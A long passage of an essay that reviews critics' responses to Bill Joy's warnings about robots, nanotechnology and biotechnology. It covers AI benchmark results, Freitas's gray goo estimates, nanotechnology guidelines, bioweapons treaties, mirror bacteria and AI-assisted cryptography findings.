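Brown and Duguid's doubts about nanotechnology and robots were more about feasibility than social resistance. They had worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto with Merkle and Drexler, whose simulations there had shown that molecular machines were possible in theory. But nobody had a detailed plan for building such machines, and Brown and Duguid thought useful systems were probably decades away.

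They were more dismissive of robots, which they said could not learn in any significant way. They considered software agents useful for sorting data but poor at work that called for judgment, initiative or tacit understanding. In their view, artificial life would remain "a metaphor for—rather than a threat to—society" at least until it could, for example, enter a debate or survive a committee meeting. The longer version cited a conference at MIT in 2000 where experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five.

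Brown and Duguid's most testable claim was that computer science was "about as far as it ever was" from a machine with a five-year-old's learning abilities, language, common sense or social skills. In 2001 they changed the wording to "almost as far". The claim was a defensible description of the machines of 2000 but a poor guide to the next 25 years.

Machines now handle language far better than any five-year-old, and they have come close to adults on some tests of common sense. One of these, SimpleBench, has more than 200 questions on everyday physical reasoning, social intelligence and verbal tricks. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9 percent. The test's makers have since crossed out their claim that people outperform every model. With only nine people tested, the two-point gap is weak evidence either that people are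 still ahead or that the model has caught up.

Machines still make mistakes that a child might not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks. Some of the questions would also be too hard for most five-year-olds, such as naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

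Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer, also found consistent weaknesses.

Results on longer tasks are different. The nonprofit METR gives AI models tasks that people have also completed, and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that, on METR's original chart, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to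 AI research were still growing fast.

AI models are still weak at judgment, which Brown and Duguid had listed among the human strengths. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason is that developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, but is harder when success is slow to confirm or difficult to define. Brown and Duguid were right about which abilities would be hard for machines, although METR was comparing the models with professional researchers rather than small children.

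None of these tests involves a physical robot, let alone one that can build another, so they do not confirm Joy's fear of a robot species. But they mean sceptics can no longer dismiss such a species as too remote to worry about on the grounds that machines cannot learn, talk or reason.

### Dertouzos on foresight

Michael Dertouzos, the director of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, argued in MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) that nobody could choose in advance which technologies to give up, because early assessments are almost always wrong. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, and built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to save the government from buying more machines. Both succeeded instead because they let people share information. Dertouzos thought people could not decide even with hindsight whether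 cars had been good for society.

If Dertouzos was right, nobody can predict that a technology will be safe either, so his argument undermines confident optimism as much as it does Joy's position. He wanted to wait until something more than imagination supported the dangers, and to stop "when danger is imminent". That requires people to recognise the danger in time, but Joy worried that with self-replication the first clear evidence might come too late.

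Dertouzos was also sceptical about intelligent machines. He wrote that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter, just as people do not become brighter by moving their arms faster. Kurzweil replied in an exchange that the magazine printed as *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. He pointed out that machines can be dangerous without human intelligence, since computer viruses copy themselves without being very intelligent. He added that if every college laboratory can make a self-replicating pathogen, people can see the danger of biotechnology without foreseeing all its uses. He accepted the dangers Joy described but, as before, rejected giving up broad fields and preferred narrower limits.

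In his rejoinder, Dertouzos compared technology to an axe, which can build a house or kill an enemy. He thought the ratio of good to evil uses would stay about the same because the ratio of good to evil people does. That misses Kurzweil's point that technology was giving individuals more power to destroy. Even if the proportion of malicious people stays the same, one who can start an epidemic can kill far more people than one with an axe. Dertouzos still agreed with the safeguards Kurzweil proposed, though he considered them only partial remedies.

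George Gilder, whose Telecosm conference had brought Joy and Kurzweil together in 1998, joined Richard Vigilante in attacking Joy on both feasibility and politics. They doubted the dangers Joy described as well as his call for relinquishment. Kurzweil again shared the critics' view of relinquishment but agreed with Joy about the dangers.

### Lanier on bad software

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought that poor software would keep most of these predictions from coming true, and joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from the superintelligent robots. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) accepted that hardware was improving exponentially but saw no similar progress in software, which was brittle ("breaks before it bends") and became harder to manage as it grew. For example, his laptop ten years earlier had taken about an hour to index its files, but his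 new one, though far faster, had so much more to index that it needed all night.

Lanier's joke rested on a serious argument that designing cheap biological weapons or runaway nanomachines would require excellent software, which he did not expect anyone to write. He called the irritating faults of computers "the best insurance our species has". His own fear was inequality. If software stayed bad, treatments to extend life would be expensive, and the very rich might become almost a separate species.

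Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, diagnosed "engineer's pessimism", the habit of being too absorbed in today's difficulties to see the long-term trend. He recalled that in 1985, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome did not believe that anyone could finish the job in 15 years. He agreed that software was improving more slowly than hardware. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled every year. As evidence, he said that three or four of his staff could do in a few months what, 25 years earlier, had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. That is roughly consistent with his estimate, but it relies on his memory of his own projects.

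Kurzweil also expected programmers to avoid much of the brittleness by using self-organising methods, such as neural networks, instead of writing out every rule. This was a good prediction. Today's language models are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text, and they now write software, which Lanier had not expected computers to do. Kurzweil was less accurate about where the methods would come from. He had emphasised detailed models of brain regions, but developers have made most of their progress without them.

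Kelly and colleagues found inconsistent answers, which shows that the brittleness Lanier described has not disappeared. But bad software was never very good protection. Unreliable programs may frustrate someone trying to design a weapon, but they also give attackers flaws to exploit. And a virus that can already spread from person to person does not need software.

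## Whether design rules, defences or treaties could contain the danger

Unlike Lanier, who expected bad engineering to keep people safe, nanotechnologists hoped to rely on good engineering, and they had started on it before Joy's essay appeared. In February 1999 a group that included Drexler, Merkle and the law professor Glenn Reynolds spent a weekend in Monterey, California, working on rules for molecular nanotechnology. These became the *Foresight Guidelines*, which the Foresight Institute revised in June 2000. Joy helped with the revision. The organisers invited him to a session in May, where he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, and the new version proposed cheaper insurance for organisations that followed the rules.

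### Machines that cannot copy themselves outdoors

The main rule, which Kurzweil cited, is against machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. To prevent such copying, the guidelines suggest designing machines to need a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or to stop working on a set date. They also suggest encrypting a machine's instructions so that any copying error would scramble them, which would keep the machine from evolving.

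Merkle's broadcast architecture goes further by keeping the plans outside the replicator. A bacterium carries a complete set of plans for itself, as did early designs for artificial replicators. In Merkle's design, a central computer holds the plans and sends instructions to many simple constructors. Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that each constructor carries out the instructions as they arrive and stores no plan of what it is building. The signals could be pulses of pressure in the surrounding liquid. A constructor that escaped would receive no signals, so it could not copy itself or build anything else. The constructors would also be smaller and simpler, and the operator could switch them to a new product by changing the broadcast. A company might therefore choose the safer design even if no rule required it.

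Living cells work in a similar way inside. The DNA in the nucleus sends out messenger molecules, and up to ten million tiny structures called ribosomes follow their instructions to build proteins. But a cell carries its nucleus with it, so this arrangement offers no protection against germs.

These rules prevent accidents among people who follow them, but someone who wants a machine to spread can put the computer back inside it. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, thought built-in safeguards would probably prevent accidents but would only partly help against abuse, which he considered the real problem. The Foresight Institute doubted a treaty for a similar reason. It argued that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who evaded it. Voluntary guidelines have the same weakness. The institute wanted to keep development tools,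 where possible, from anyone who had not agreed to the rules. It also suggested that later versions of the guidelines might have legal force, with random inspections and stiff penalties, which is close to what Joy had in mind.

The guidelines had a modest reception. Their first corporate supporter was Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed both Merkle and Robert Freitas. The physicist Freeman Dyson found them "a bit too cautious". In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and defensive technologies. Freitas and Merkle complained that the final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

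### How fast gray goo could spread

If somebody ignored the rules, people would need a defence, and its success would depend on how much warning they had. Freitas (2000) tried to calculate how much warning there would be in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He wrote the paper in April and cited Joy's essay as one reason for it. "Ecophagy" is his word for the consumption of the environment by replicating machines.

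He began by ignoring every limit except the speed of copying. If the machines start with a total mass *M*₀ and put each new part to work immediately, their mass after time *t* is

*M* = *M*₀ exp(*t*/τ),

where τ is the replication time. Freitas thought the smallest machine that could feed on living matter of every kind would have about 70 million atoms and a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. He estimated the mass of all living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. About 23 percent of that is carbon, the main ingredient of the machines, so they could grow to about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. That is 7 × 10³² times the mass of the first machine, which gives

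*t* = τ ln(7 × 10³²) ≈ 76τ.

Freitas considered 100 seconds a reasonable minimum for τ, the time a machine takes to copy itself. On that assumption, a single machine and its copies could destroy the biosphere in 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. If each machine had to be complete before it could start copying itself, the population would have to double 109 times, which would take about three hours.

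The machines would also have to travel. Drifting on the wind at ten metres a second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, so distance is a good protection against a laboratory accident. It is a poor one against a well-equipped attacker, who could release them in many places. With 100 million evenly spaced sites, the spread would take only 200 seconds.

Freitas thought waste heat was a more serious obstacle. He used Drexler's estimate that making a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 megajoules, so converting the whole biosphere would release 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth sheds extra heat by radiating it into space, and must warm to radiate more. In Freitas's simplified model, a planet 4°C warmer would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it received from the sun. At that rate, radiating the heat away would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.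 He chose 4°C because climate monitoring would immediately detect warming of about that size. Machines that spread faster would heat the planet more and be easier to notice.

The figure of 20 months is probably too long. Freitas calculated elsewhere in the paper that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat in his estimate. Machines powered by the living things they consumed could not release more than that, so they could finish in about four months while causing the same 4°C of warming.

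Freitas wrote in his abstract that all the scenarios he examined appear to permit early detection, but one of them leaves very little time. In the "gray dust" scenario, airborne machines that live on sunlight and the carbon in the air would block out the sun in about two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect them at 1 percent of that density, only three and a half hours before the blackout. Freitas hoped that better dust monitors would give earlier warning. He also pointed out that once the machines began to shade one another, their growth would stop accelerating and the defenders could catch up.

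In his response to Joy, the nanotechnologist Robert Freitas recommended watching the Earth from satellites for unexplained hot spots and starting a long research programme on defences. He also called for a small part of the relinquishment Joy wanted, an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves. Computer simulations of them could continue.

### Whether a shield could work

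Hal Finney, a regular contributor to the extropians' debates, welcomed the numbers but disputed the conclusion. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list post of 13 May, Finney (2000) objected that the warning time depended on very inefficient machines. Plants need only 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. If the machines needed 10 megajoules instead of 100, one of Freitas's faster scenarios would shrink from seven months to about three weeks. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory. Freitas had considered this too, and his table shows the final doubling then taking about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water the machines needed. But he expected early designs to be wasteful, especially if they had to digest every kind of living matter.

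Finney's more important objection was that Freitas had given the defenders a great advantage in technology without explaining how they would get it. To protect all plants, animals and other complex life, Freitas imagined about 10²¹ microscopic machines that would enter and examine every cell roughly once a year. They would have a total volume of only 1,000 cubic metres and use about 0.1 percent of the power that people generate. Finney replied that this defence would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that gray goo could destroy the world "ten times over" before anyone built it.

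Freitas gave reasons why defenders with equal technology might win. The defenders could put their machines in place beforehand, and those machines would not have to spend effort on copying themselves. Disabling a complicated machine is also usually easier than building one. These arguments are reasonable if both sides are ready, but they do not apply if the attackers are ready years earlier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, agreed with Finney the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), adding that real attackers would try to detect the defending machines and hide from them. He pointed out that people could not reliably protect even their own computers, though they controlled everything inside them. He also thought Freitas's proposed moratorium was a mistake, because asking for one so early might cause a media panic and a ban on all nanotechnology.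 He preferred voluntary guidelines.

Joy argued in Wired that a shield might attack the biosphere. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes Joy's later complaint that a defence against global ecophagy seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine people trying to deploy it. Freitas wanted most of the defenders to be unable to replicate, so that they could not become a new kind of gray goo. But they would enter every person's cells from time to time and could destroy what they found there. A mistake in recognising the enemy, or an intruder who took control of them, could be catastrophic. Freitas answered, much as Kurzweil had, that blocking work on defences would leave people helpless.

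He thought Joy had come to share this view by December 2003, when Joy told Reiss that people should do whatever they could to "give the good guys a head start". The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* also welcomed the remark. It sounds like Freitas's policy of helping responsible developers while hindering the others. But Joy did not mention a shield, and slowing the bad guys down can also create a head start. In the same interview, Joy said that he stood by everything he had written and asked why people were in such a hurry.

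### The record on biological weapons

Joy's main evidence that relinquishment could work was the American decision to give up biological weapons, and the 1972 convention that followed. James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007) that the Soviet Union signed the convention but then secretly expanded its programme, and that other signatories did the same. Soviet scientists explored combinations of anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

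Joy wanted a verification regime similar to the one for biological weapons but much larger, yet the Biological Weapons Convention had no means of investigation or enforcement. In the 1990s governments discussed adding spot inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected the proposal, partly to protect the secrets of its biotechnology companies and its own defence research. The United States withdrew only from the talks on inspections and remained a member of the convention, although Hughes describes this as a withdrawal from the convention itself.

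The Americans gave up their biological weapons without suffering the disaster that More's argument about unilateral disarmament suggests, and they kept the medical research needed for defence. Reynolds notes that many countries have possessed such weapons for decades without making significant military use of them. Moral disgust may have contributed to this restraint, as the Foresight Institute suggests, but the weapons are also hard to control on a battlefield. The precedent shows that a country can safely give up a dangerous technology while others cheat, but it is less reassuring for self-replicating weapons, because a single cheat might be enough to cause disaster.

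### Bans, secrecy and world government

Reynolds thought that a ban on nanotechnology would produce more programmes like the Soviet one. In a passage from June 2000 that Freitas quotes, he predicted that governments would secretly sponsor the forbidden work, often with poor safety precautions. He also argued that because a British law of 1875 barred private experiments with explosives and rockets, German missiles fell on London in the Second World War instead of British missiles on Germany. He probably overstated the law's effect, since the United States had no such ban and did not have a missile like Germany's either.

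Reynolds made a better case against a ban in 2003. He argued that a narrow ban on assemblers would permit almost all the research needed to build them, while a broad one would cover chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology. Inspectors would have little to look for, because researchers used computers and microscopes that laboratories could build cheaply themselves. Researchers in neighbouring fields would have to wait for official approval. Like Kurzweil, Reynolds also expected that a ban some people evaded would give the wrong people a monopoly.

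Most of this is an argument against giving up the whole field. Reynolds had some reason to attribute that idea to Joy. He cited a February 2001 newspaper report in which Joy suggested that science should perhaps stop manipulating genes, even if gene therapy might save a child with cancer. Reynolds accepted that a moratorium on particular kinds of nanotechnology might be appropriate one day. His model was the American guidelines on genetic engineering from the 1970s, which private companies followed voluntarily and the authorities relaxed as experience grew. But those guidelines dealt mainly with accidents in respectable laboratories, so their success is little evidence that similar rules would stop people who intend harm.

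The writer Robert Wright concluded from the difficulty of enforcement that any controls would have to be global. In an April 2000 column for Beliefnet, he dismissed Joy's fears about robots but took engineered germs seriously, and thought that tiny replicating machines would pose the same problem because both are small, cheap and hard to contain. If the United States alone limited research, he argued, its scientists would leave, and policing one country would not stop an epidemic that began in another. Wright saw global controls as a step towards world governance. He thought they could work in principle but might require massive intrusions on privacy and civil liberty.

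Hughes was more enthusiastic. He rejected relinquishment as impractical, but also thought self-regulation by scientists, companies or individual countries would be inadequate. He wanted international agencies with the power to inspect laboratories and to call for sanctions or even military force. They would use automated surveillance, including Freitas's satellites, and monitor scientific publications for dangerous lines of research. He also liked a proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church to register machines that make DNA, sell them only to approved laboratories and program them to refuse dangerous sequences.

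Church's proposal is useful because it controls equipment that many users need, so inspectors do not have to find every user. The rest of Hughes's plan has the same weakness as Joy's. Hughes admitted that small laboratories could deceive inspectors and that artificial intelligence research needs no particular facility. He argued that governments would never agree to a global ban, but they had also refused the much milder inspections proposed for biological weapons. He acknowledged that his agencies might sound as unrealistic as relinquishment, but said there was no other choice.

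### Mirror bacteria and cryptography

More recent attempts at restraint have been much narrower. In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in the journal Science. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and mirror bacteria would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. The scientists feared that immune systems might not recognise such bacteria and that the viruses that normally attack bacteria could not infect them. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support work towards creating them. They would allow research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines, to continue.

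The scientists' opposition to creating mirror bacteria is what Kurzweil meant by fine-grained relinquishment, and it also meets Joy's definition because it limits the pursuit of knowledge. They did not think design rules were enough, so they opposed creating even mirror bacteria with built-in containment, whereas the Foresight Institute had hoped that similar safeguards would make replicators acceptable. Nobody could yet make mirror bacteria, and the scientists thought it would take at least another decade and a great deal of work, an advantage that Joy did not expect people to have. A few funders and laboratories can therefore make a difference, at least until the work becomes easier.

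Anthropic and OpenAI had already made dangerous discoveries in cryptography, where they found weaknesses with the help of their AI models and reported them to the American government. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, of 5 December, did not announce a pause. It said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that the companies had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

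The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, also from December 2026, she argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This is a strong objection to a pause, because other people could find the same weaknesses while the defenders' research was stopped. It counts less against keeping the details private for a while, since that gives engineers time to replace a broken code. Joy and Kurzweil had asked for similar secrecy about the 1918 influenza genome, but nobody can redesign the human body to remove its vulnerability to a virus.
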